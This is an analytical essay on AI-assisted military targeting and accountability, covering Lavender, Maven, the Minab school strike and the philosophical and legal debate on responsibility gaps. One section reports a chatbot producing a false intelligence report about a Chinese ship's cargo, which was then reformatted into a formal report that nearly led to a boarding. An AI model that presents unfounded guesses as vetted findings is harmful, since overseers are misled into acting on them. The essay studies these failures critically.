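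Failing to fire can also kill. In May 1987, 14 months before the Vincennes shootdown, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired back. Fogarty listed the attack among the influences on Rogers' decision. The United States had sent Aegis cruisers to the Gulf partly because of Iran's Silkworm missiles. A crew would have had no time to discuss its response to a Silkworm, which Crowe said could reach a ship within seconds of launch.

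People can keep the decision to open fire even when a weapon is in automatic mode, as with the counter-rocket gun. On the morning of the shootdown, one of the Vincennes' close-in guns, a last defence against missiles, was set to automatic but also to "hold fire".

Limiting automatic fire to certain types of target can fail when the computer misclassifies an aircraft. A rule that allowed automatic fire only against ballistic missiles would not have protected the F/A-18, because the computer had classified it as one. Limits based on location do not depend on that classification. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, and a battery could be set not to fire automatically into them. An enemy who discovered a corridor could send missiles through it, so planners would have to keep changing the routes and make sure every battery received the changes.

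The board also called for more operator oversight and control of major actions, even though it expected future wars to be more demanding, with crews facing aircraft and missiles at the same time. A crew could keep manual control while threats were few and switch to automatic fire when a large attack began, but it would have to recognise the attack in time and remember to switch back before friendly aircraft returned.

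## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

No armed force has published an account of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza or Iran comparable to the inquiries into the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, which included timings, technical findings and the crews' accounts. Israel, the US military and the software's suppliers have publicly described what some of the programs do. But most of what outsiders know about how people used them comes from officers and officials who spoke anonymously to journalists, and Israel denies some of what they said.

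### Lavender and the Gospel

Two Israeli systems have received the most attention. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender, according to officers who used it, scores individual people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

Israel's military said on its website in November 2023 that its Gospel system helped produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told an Israeli newspaper that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

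Lavender became widely known in April 2024 through an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, which drew on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software had learned the habits of known militants, such as belonging to certain WhatsApp groups or often changing phones, and looked for the same habits in the rest of the population. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Another program alerted the military when a marked man entered his family home, where the air force often bombed him.

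The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were right. Commanders then let officers act on the list without examining why the software had picked each person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

One person spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, compared with more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the names were wrong, though Israel did not attack everyone on the list. The reported mistakes included police officers, civil defence workers and men who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone. Checking that the target was male would have caught few of these mistakes. If the officers' account is accurate, they had largely delegated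 the decision about who was a militant to AI, even though a person approved every strike.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was a militant, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

The first part of the denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. In it, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that found new suspects by their similarity to known Hamas members. The rest of the denial and the officers' account could both be true, since the rules may have required an examination that officers under pressure skipped. Accounts from six people are not enough to establish how common the 20-second approvals were. The military could settle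 much of the dispute by publishing how long officers kept each file open and how many names they rejected.

### The risks commanders accepted

A person decides how high a score must be for someone to be identified as a militant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people score above a high cut-off and 5 per cent of them are not militants. Lowering the cut-off adds 27,000 people, of whom 12 per cent are not militants. The whole list is still about 90 per cent accurate, but the change has added 3,240 non-militants to the original 500. The officers told Abraham that the cut-off changed during the war, and that a lower one produced more targets.

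Commanders also decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. Abraham's sources said the limit in the first weeks was 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza the limit had often been zero and rarely reached ten. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules changed after the Hamas attack but said its forces continued to act lawfully.

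A simple model helps to compare the two kinds of error. If a force makes n strikes on individuals, a fraction e of the targets are not militants, and each strike kills c bystanders on average, then the number of civilians killed is

n × (e + c)

If 10 of every 100 strikes hit a civilian misidentified as a target, and each strike kills an average of 5 bystanders (an invented figure), 100 strikes would kill 510 civilians, 500 of them bystanders. Software that never misidentified anyone would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and reduce the deaths to 450. If the error rate stayed the same but commanders allowed only strikes that killed an average of one bystander, 110 civilians would die. In this example, limiting bystander deaths prevents far more civilian deaths than making the software perfectly accurate.

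This supports the view that Israeli commanders, more than AI, determined how many civilians died. The software still matters because AI can increase the number of targets. A generous limit on civilian deaths per target does less harm when analysts can find only 50 targets a year. With 100 new targets a day, the same limit can lead to thousands of deaths.

Software may also have affected how many civilians died in each strike. Abraham's sources said that the military often estimated how many people were in a house from how many had left the neighbourhood. If half the residents had gone, it counted a house of ten people as having five. This may be accurate on average, but it badly undercounts a family that stayed behind or took in relatives. An officer could comply with the limit on civilian deaths on paper while killing far more people than it allowed.

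### Maven in the Iran war

The United States acknowledged using AI to help choose targets well before its war with Iran. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, records that American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. That month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that machine learning from Project Maven had helped find them. According to Airwars, this was the first time the US military had publicly said it used AI for particular strikes.

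The war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was much larger. Two weeks after it began, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's role at a Palantir conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven combined intelligence on one map, identified the unit best placed to strike a target, and drafted courses of action that covered the direction of attack and the weapons.

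Maven's language model was Claude, made by Anthropic, which was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents whose contents then fed into Maven. His sources said Maven itself could suggest and rank targets.

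A summary can influence a strike without recommending it. If a summary of a naval compound's file leaves out the one document that mentions children at the gate, an officer may approve the strike believing she has reviewed the intelligence.

Besides Claude, the US military reportedly used Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's AI company, in the war. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government said the military had used Grok to enable strikes. The government made the statement while defending Musk's data centre in court, where it had a reason to stress the model's military importance.

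The published accuracy figures for Maven's image recognition are poor, but they are also old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are most relevant to finding vehicles and other mobile targets. Many of the first day's targets were probably fixed sites that the United States had listed years earlier, and the main risk for those was that the list was out of date.

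### Review time for 1,000 targets

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in that time would have about 86 seconds for each. The actual review time depends on how many people shared the work and when they started, so the number of strikes alone doesn't show whether the targets were checked properly.

The table is based on the assumption that reviewers work in shifts around the clock and examine only the 1,000 targets struck, with one person examining each target.

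| People reviewing at any time | All reviews on the day | Reviews spread over the two weeks before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 6 hours 43 minutes |

If the staff had to consider 3,000 candidates to choose 1,000, or if three people had to examine each target, the time available for each review would fall by two-thirds. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took.

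For fixed targets, the right-hand column is probably more realistic. Albergotti's sources said that Central Command maintains a list compiled over decades, which military lawyers examine, and that people would have looked at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the attack. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had added hundreds of sites to the potential target lists in the preceding weeks. Reviewers would have had to divide their time between those sites and entries that had been on the list for years.

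Still, a basic check of each target would have required few staff. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compare recent and old satellite images of a site and search for it on public maps. Checking a thousand targets would take 500 hours, which three people working 12-hour days could finish in two weeks. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total after a month at 13,000 targets, or about 430 a day. Checking them at that pace would have taken 18 such analysts, a small number for a military that could strike so many targets.

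The speed also achieved less than its supporters had hoped. By July, O'Connor reports, Admiral Brad Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and shipping. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war is only one case, and Iran might have done more damage if American strikes had been slower. But if the United States was running out of worthwhile targets, finding the next one faster was of little use, and it could have spent a few more hours checking with little disadvantage.

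### The school in Minab

On the first morning, US forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on the same block as buildings used by the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which Just Security considers a lawful military target. The school building had once been part of that compound.

The New York Times (2026) used satellite images to trace how the building changed. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up that separated it from the base. The images also showed that the building's watchtowers were gone, that it had three public entrances and a sports field, and that its walls were blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, nevertheless referred the building to Central Command with a code that marked it as military.

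According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report on the inquiry's findings, an American intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, and the warning never reached commanders.

That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office described long-standing problems with it in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old.

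The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. That would date them to about 2019, when the fence had already stood for at least three years, so their age cannot fully explain the mistake. Someone also had to notice the fence and recognise what it meant, which is difficult when the site is labelled "naval facility" and there is no earlier image for comparison.

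Target vetting, an optional step in US doctrine, could also have caught the error. During this step, intelligence agencies check whether the information behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting.

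The provincial governor said the attack came at about 10:45 a.m. (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school. Counts of the dead vary.

| Source of the count | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, March | At least 175 | "Scores" |
| UN communication, July | At least 168 | Not stated |
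| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| O'Connor, November | 156 | 120 |

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports both UN figures and notes that the 168 came from information the UN had received and was not a final count. Early tolls after an attack often include missing people or count some victims twice, which may explain the fall from 175, though bodies can also go unidentified. By any of these counts, the strike would be one of the deadliest American attacks on civilians in decades.

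### A bad record, a fast campaign and trust in the software

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts rather than AI, which many people had immediately suspected. They said the analysts had missed changes in the images and public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database, and that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. An internet search could have found the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings.

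The evidence for a human and database error is strong, since it includes both the satellite images and the account of the unlinked note. The claim that AI would have caught the error is more speculative, because nobody has reported testing Maven on this site. Computer vision can compare old and new images, but by Albergotti's account reviewers would normally have requested a comparison only after noticing an anomaly themselves, so it gives little protection against errors that nobody suspects.

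Automatically comparing every target with public maps would be more useful. Suppose the check flags 100 of 1,000 targets because a school or clinic appears nearby, and a person needs half an hour to review each one. Staff would spend 50 hours on the reviews and might find that 95 flags were false alarms and five targets needed changes. After seeing that many false alarms, officers may start dismissing flags in seconds, as many people do with other warnings. The check would also miss any school that public maps did not show.

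Speed is a less convincing explanation for the original error, which had been in the database since at least 2019. Speed could help explain why nobody corrected it in time. Feldstein thinks operators had too little time to review the files, and The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal warning that human review of lethal decisions lacked funding. But if staff had weeks to prepare and still did not check, the cause was probably a shortage of people or a failure to prioritize checking, more than the speed of the software.

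Staffing decisions support this. Congress had created a Pentagon office to help prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth drastically cut it soon after taking office in 2025. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg found that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school site before the strike, and linked this to cuts and to decisions about the team's role. The specialists might still have missed the school, but their job included looking for such places.

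Bloomberg's account also contains the best evidence of over-reliance on AI. People involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility and that Maven listed it among its recommended sites for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes.

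This is a more direct claim of automation bias in a real war than any experiment can offer, but it comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have had reason to blame the software or their colleagues. Trust in Maven is also hard to separate from trust in the database. An officer who believed the label "IRGC facility" would have made the same mistake reading it in a spreadsheet. To show that Maven made things worse, investigators would have to find that officers challenged its targets less often than equally doubtful ones from human analysts.

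The table sorts the main claims by the evidence behind them.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A fence separated the school from the base by 2016 | Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times |
| An analyst reported the change in 2019 | Press accounts of the unpublished inquiry |
| Maven recommended the site | Anonymous people involved in the review |
| Some staff trusted Maven too much | Anonymous people involved in the review |
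| A person made the final decision | US doctrine, and the opinion of the retired general David Petraeus |
| Intelligence agencies vetted the target | Unknown |

All three explanations are probably partly right. An outdated record made the school look like a target, Maven carried that record into a strike plan, and thinly staffed checks failed to stop it. The outdated record was the main cause, because a correct entry would have kept the school off the target list.

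AI may also have contributed by making the plan larger. If planners had been able to strike only 100 targets, which was the earlier limit according to CSIS, they might have postponed striking a minor naval compound in Minab, giving someone more time to find the 2019 note. That depends on how highly the compound ranked, which the Pentagon has not disclosed.

No public account of the strike suggests that the missiles chose the school. They appear to have hit the place people had selected, so a rule against autonomous weapons would not have prevented the attack. Some commentary has nonetheless treated it as a failure of such weapons. For instance, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the attack exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

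### Palantir's answer and the unpublished inquiry

Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. The former officials who spoke to O'Connor largely agreed that the AI systems had worked as their designers intended. If the database listed the school as a naval facility and Maven reproduced that label, Maven did not malfunction.

A product can be dangerous because of a flawed design even when it works as intended. Maven is meant to bring scattered information together, yet the most important fact about this building was stored in a tool with no link to the target database. A well-designed screen might have shown when someone last confirmed the building's use, and warned the officer if no one ever had or if the last confirmation was seven years old. This warning would need a date in the database and a rule about how old the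 information could be, but not advanced AI.

Militaries, as the customers, share responsibility for that design. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and therefore don't get them. He also thinks AI that copies existing practice will repeat that practice's false assumptions faster, and that the main danger is failing to check results afterwards.

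TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new focus on civilian protection and links it to the political challenge it faces in a divided Washington. After the press reported the findings about the databases, the Pentagon announced an initiative to use AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task without a person directing each one. Agents could search neglected databases for notes like the one from 2019, but if they can also add targets to a list, they will create more work for the people who check it. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question the machine's recommendations, but at Minab they would have needed the unlinked note or a current picture to know there was anything to question.

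The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Associated Press (2026) found that, more than 120 days after the attack, the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school.

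In July, members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). The elections took place on 3 November, and the report was still unpublished on 26 November.

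The delay also limits what other forces buying systems like Maven can learn from Minab. They need to know which record the reviewers saw, how long they looked at it and whether any of them could have stopped the strike. The Patriot inquiries, by comparison, led to specific recommendations about identification codes, training and safe corridors for aircraft.

### The report about a Chinese ship

People supplied the wrong information that software passed on at Minab, but in another case during the same war the AI itself apparently produced it. CNN first reported the case in September 2026 (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). That spring, an intelligence report had circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

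US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

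ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the report came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI a second time, to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

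The second step, in which the AI presented its own guess as a formal report, may have done as much harm as the first. A colleague who saw the strange answer in a chat window might have doubted it and asked to see the manifest. A formal report suggests that a trained person has weighed the sources, so officers who later received it had to judge the claim without knowing how weak its basis was.

CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, or what the ship was really carrying. Without knowing the cargo, it is hard to diagnose the error. The model may have invented the components, or confused an ordinary industrial part with one that also has nuclear uses. The analyst may have asked a leading question, or the underlying intelligence may have been ambiguous. Only the first of these would be purely the model's fault, and each would need a different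 remedy.

Nobody has explained what prompted officials to re-examine the intelligence. The Jerusalem Post reports that a Special Operations Command analyst discovered the use of AI, while ynet and *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) credit officials who examined the intelligence. If a routine check before every boarding caught the mistake, the system worked, though dangerously late, but if one officer happened to become suspicious, the next false report might get through.

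One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". This is one person's judgement, and China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. The military has not given its account. Special Operations Command Pacific, which supplied the original information, and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. Central Command did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

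Shipments of nuclear components are probably so rare that most alarms would be false even if the software seldom made mistakes, as with the missile warning Petrov received. An alarm would be more likely to be correct if the analyst already had good reason to suspect the ship, but the reason this analyst was examining that manifest is not public.

Schuler reports that different parts of the US military use different AI tools and safety procedures, and have no common standard for checking the tools' output. A simple standard would require every AI-assisted report to carry a label and a link to the original evidence. The officer planning the boarding could then read the relevant line of the manifest herself, or ask someone who knows the trade what the item is. The label and link would also help stop a second program from counting the first one's report as independent confirmation.

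In this case the military had time for such a check because it had to assemble a boarding party and send aircraft first. If the same false report had proposed a missile strike on a moving target, the officers might have had only a few minutes to find out where the report came from.

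## Who is responsible when a delegated decision goes wrong

Publishing the Pentagon's findings on Minab would help establish who did what, but it might not reveal anyone who deserves punishment. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine's action causes a wrong and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. A similar problem arises in criminal law, because most serious crimes depend on what the accused knew or intended.

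### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its sensors have correctly registered the surrender. It attacks anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument about who should stand trial instead runs roughly like this:

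1. A just war requires that someone can answer for each death.
2. The programmer cannot fairly answer for these deaths, because the machine learns from experience and makes choices that the programmer neither predicted nor controlled.
3. The commander cannot, because the machine chose the target.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

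Sparrow supports the first step by arguing that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that courts cannot deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that would typically cause deaths for which nobody is to blame.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, reply that societies accept some deaths for which nobody is to blame. An engineer must build a bridge to a set standard, an official must inspect it, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If they all do so and a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge, nobody is to blame for any deaths. Simpson and Müller call the required reliability a "tolerance level", and argue that autonomous weapons are permissible if they meet one that distributes risk fairly.

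It is hard to prove that a system meets a tolerance level. Suppose the limit is one wrongful strike in 1,000. A system that exactly met it would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrongful strike in its first 1,000, so a single wrongful strike would not show that the system was faulty. To be 95 per cent confident that the system met the limit, an army would need about 3,000 strikes with none wrongful, and would have to investigate all of them. It is even harder to show that the risk is fair, because a family living near a target gets nothing in return for it, unlike people who cross a bridge and benefit from using it.

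The second step is weaker than it looks. Sparrow compares programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. But a developer can stop a model from learning before release and test that fixed version. Sparrow also accepts that negligent programmers are to blame, although a maker who discloses a known weakness passes responsibility to whoever uses the weapon anyway.

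Most of the dispute is about the commander. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. He thinks holding the officer responsible becomes unfair as machines make more of their own choices, and compares the machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too immature to take the blame. Simpson and Müller argue that this comparison supports holding commanders responsible. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for the people they killed. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, just as it is negligent to let a learner driver take the car out alone.

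That reply works well when the commander had reason to think the machine was not ready, but less well when years of testing gave her good reason to trust it. Sparrow's gap then remains only for the rare failure of a well-tested system, which is much more like the bridge in the flood than an army of children.

Someone could also agree in advance to take the blame. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility, and suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept it for whatever a robot does. A general asked to accept it would have a strong reason to demand good tests first. But criminal courts punish people for what they did and knew, and sending a volunteer to prison for what a machine did would look like scapegoating. Advance acceptance makes more sense as a basis for dismissal, discipline or compensation.

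Sparrow argues against blaming the machine because punishment has to make the offender suffer. If a machine could suffer in a way that mattered morally, sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges this argument. An army could prevent repeats by withdrawing or retraining a faulty system, but a grieving family would probably not regard that as justice.

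The full argument applies to few weapons in use, as Sparrow acknowledged in 2007. But he also described a case much closer to Maven, in which software labels aircraft on a pilot's screen as friendly or hostile and the pilot relies on those labels when deciding whether to fire. The pilot makes the final decision, but it may be unfair to blame him if the label was wrong.

### Moral crumple zones

In practice, people often blame the pilot. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, because the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system he or she barely controlled.

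Her first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and a different tank, which stayed full, misled the operators. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Headlines blamed human error, but managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

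The operators made the accident worse, and Elish does not deny it, but she argues that they were blamed out of proportion to their control. Comparing blame with control is also useful in a targeting cell. An officer with 20 seconds to review each name can refuse one strike, while the commander who set that pace can change how all of them are reviewed. An inquiry that disciplines only the officer punishes the person with the least power to prevent the next mistake.

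An investigation can fail by blaming the operator too much or by finding nobody at fault. The inquiry into the Vincennes shootdown, for example, found no negligence by the crew, although they had misreported what their own system recorded.

### What the law requires

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to take constant care to spare civilians. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the duty of precaution as customary law. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a pilot under fire has to check less than a staff with weeks to prepare. What is feasible also depends on rank. Kumar (2026) points out in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that a senior commander can order measures that a junior one has no authority to take.

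Breaking the law of war is not always a crime. *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) gives the example of confiscating a prisoner of war's guitar, which violates the rule that prisoners may have musical instruments but which no court would treat as a war crime. A failure to take precautions can kill hundreds of people, yet the states that drafted the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, deliberately left it off the statute's list of crimes. Rona, who helped draft the detailed definitions, says the states considered the standard too vague for criminal punishment.

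| Legal route | Who could be liable | What a court would have to find |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to take precautions | The state | People acting for the state left out a feasible check |
| Attacking civilians, a war crime | Individuals | Intent, or in some courts recklessness |
| Command responsibility | Commanders | A subordinate's crime that the commander knew or should have known about, and failed to prevent or punish |
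| Dereliction of duty, under US military law | Uniformed personnel | A duty they knew or should have known about, and a wilful or negligent failure to perform it |

The second row is the most disputed. An officer is reckless if she knows that a building may well be a school and bombs it anyway, and negligent if it never occurs to her to check. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that someone who "recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully". The Rome Statute's general rule is stricter, requiring intent and knowledge, and the US military usually reserves the word "willfully" for deliberate acts. Negligence alone does not make an attack a war crime under any of these standards.

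Command responsibility seems better suited to AI, because it can apply to people who gave no unlawful order. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders meet the knowledge test if they should have known of the crime. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says that a commander must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but the Statute applies that test to civilian superiors.

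Even so, command responsibility depends on a subordinate having committed a crime, which software cannot do. If the software labels the wrong building as a target, and the officer who approves the strike sincerely believes the label, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented or punished. This is the closest legal counterpart to Sparrow's gap, and it can arise even with a person in the loop.

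States have fewer ways to avoid responsibility than individuals, because a state answers for what its armed forces do whether or not any individual is guilty. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction*, a 2022 article, argues that the state always remains responsible because a commander has to authorise the weapon's use. It proposes treating the conduct of systems that could rewrite their own rules like that of a state organ, such as an army unit.

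### When a person approves the machine's advice

A recommendation system divides the knowledge required for criminal liability among several people. One person knows that the records are old, another knows how often the software is wrong, and a third approves the strike without knowing either, and all three may have acted in good faith.

Suppose an officer approves 1,000 recommended targets, each with a one in 200 chance of being a civilian building. She can be 99.5 per cent confident about each one, so no single approval looks reckless. Yet the chance that at least one is wrong is more than 99 per cent, and on average five will be. A court that examined only the strike that went wrong might excuse her. A commander who knew the error rate and still allowed only a minute per target would have a much weaker defence, because he could foresee that mistakes were nearly certain.

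AI lets a force approve many more targets with the same number of people, and its developers can measure the system's error rate in advance. Large human staffs also make predictable mistakes, but these two differences make it harder for senior officers to say they could not have foreseen the result. Rona expects those who set the policies to be easier to prosecute than those who carried out the attack, since subordinates are usually liable only if they knew their orders were unlawful or the orders were manifestly unlawful.

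Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) also concludes that a commander who relies on AI has to verify the system as well as the target. Having a person present does not satisfy this duty if unreliable software has shaped everything that person sees. In practice, the commander would have to know how old the data were, how accurate the software was for that type of target, and how often reviewers rejected its suggestions.

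Better software may also raise the legal standard that armies must meet. If a program can compare 1,000 sites with public maps overnight, a staff can no longer argue that checking them all was impracticable. If an army buys AI to find targets faster but not to check them, that purchase could be evidence against it.

### Who could be liable for Minab

Lawyers largely agree that the strike broke the duty of precaution. The school stood on a fixed site, the United States had time to prepare, and public sources identified the building as a school. More than 100 US-based experts in international law signed a statement in April saying that the strike probably violated the law and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. The officers could argue that they acted in good faith on the information they had, a defence that the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* accepts. Good faith may excuse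 the officer who read the outdated label, but it does not explain why nobody had updated it.

In its introduction to Boothby's guest post *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026), the blog Lawfire raised the question of why Iran would put a school next to a military site. The school's location would matter more if fragments from a strike on the base had killed the children. Public evidence suggests that the missiles hit the school because it was on the target list, so Iran's choice of location does little to excuse the attackers.

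The analyst who reported the change in 2019 would be at fault only if the job also included correcting the target database. The case is stronger against staff who later reviewed the building and left the entry unchanged. To convict one of them of dereliction, a prosecutor would have to identify a service member who had a duty to correct the entry and neglected it. A war crime conviction would require much more, including proof that the person knew the building was, or might well be, a school.

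**The database agency.** The Defense Intelligence Agency can't stand trial at a court martial, and its civilian staff could not be charged with dereliction, which covers only uniformed personnel. When many people neglect a database over years, each also bears only a small share of the fault. Sgourdou (2026), in HuffPost Greece, relays a CNN report that US military personnel ignored warnings about old data in the database. Whether they were reckless could depend on how specific those warnings were. A warning attached to the Minab entry would be strong evidence of recklessness, while a general notice that some entries were old would give little reason to doubt the entry for one building.

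**The approving commander.** If the 2019 report never reached the commanders, as press accounts of the inquiry say, intent would be very hard to prove. A commander could still be derelict for failing to require recent images or an intelligence check. The interval between the missiles could change this. Just Security's March account describes three impacts and says that after the first, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and phoned their parents. The UN mission later counted two missiles. If someone watching live video saw children and let another missile continue when it could have been diverted, that person would have had the knowledge that a war crimes charge requires. If all the missiles were already on their way and nobody was watching, the later impacts add little to the case against any individual.

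Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is further from the decision. Kumar cites a ProPublica finding that the Pentagon dismantled 90 per cent of its civilian-harm teams under him, and both she and Rona point to his attacks on "stupid" rules of engagement. To hold him criminally responsible, a court would need to connect those policies to this strike. If it treated him as a civilian superior, the stricter test of conscious disregard would apply, and the court would still need to find that a subordinate had committed a crime.

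Palantir, which makes Maven, could be held responsible if it had known of a dangerous defect in the software and hidden it. It would be less responsible if it had only passed on a label that the military supplied. Marta Bo, a researcher quoted in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), says that such platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks, and that military planners choose the settings. If Maven had that function and planners did not use it, most of the fault would shift from the company to the military. US courts also protect military suppliers that built what the government approved and warned it of the dangers they knew about, which is close to Sparrow's point about disclosed weaknesses.

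Bo goes further than most, arguing that the strike's planners failed to verify so obviously that it would be hard to deny that they either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. Gross carelessness can be evidence of recklessness, but people can consciously accept a risk only if they are aware of it. No public evidence yet shows that the officers who approved this target had any reason to doubt the entry.

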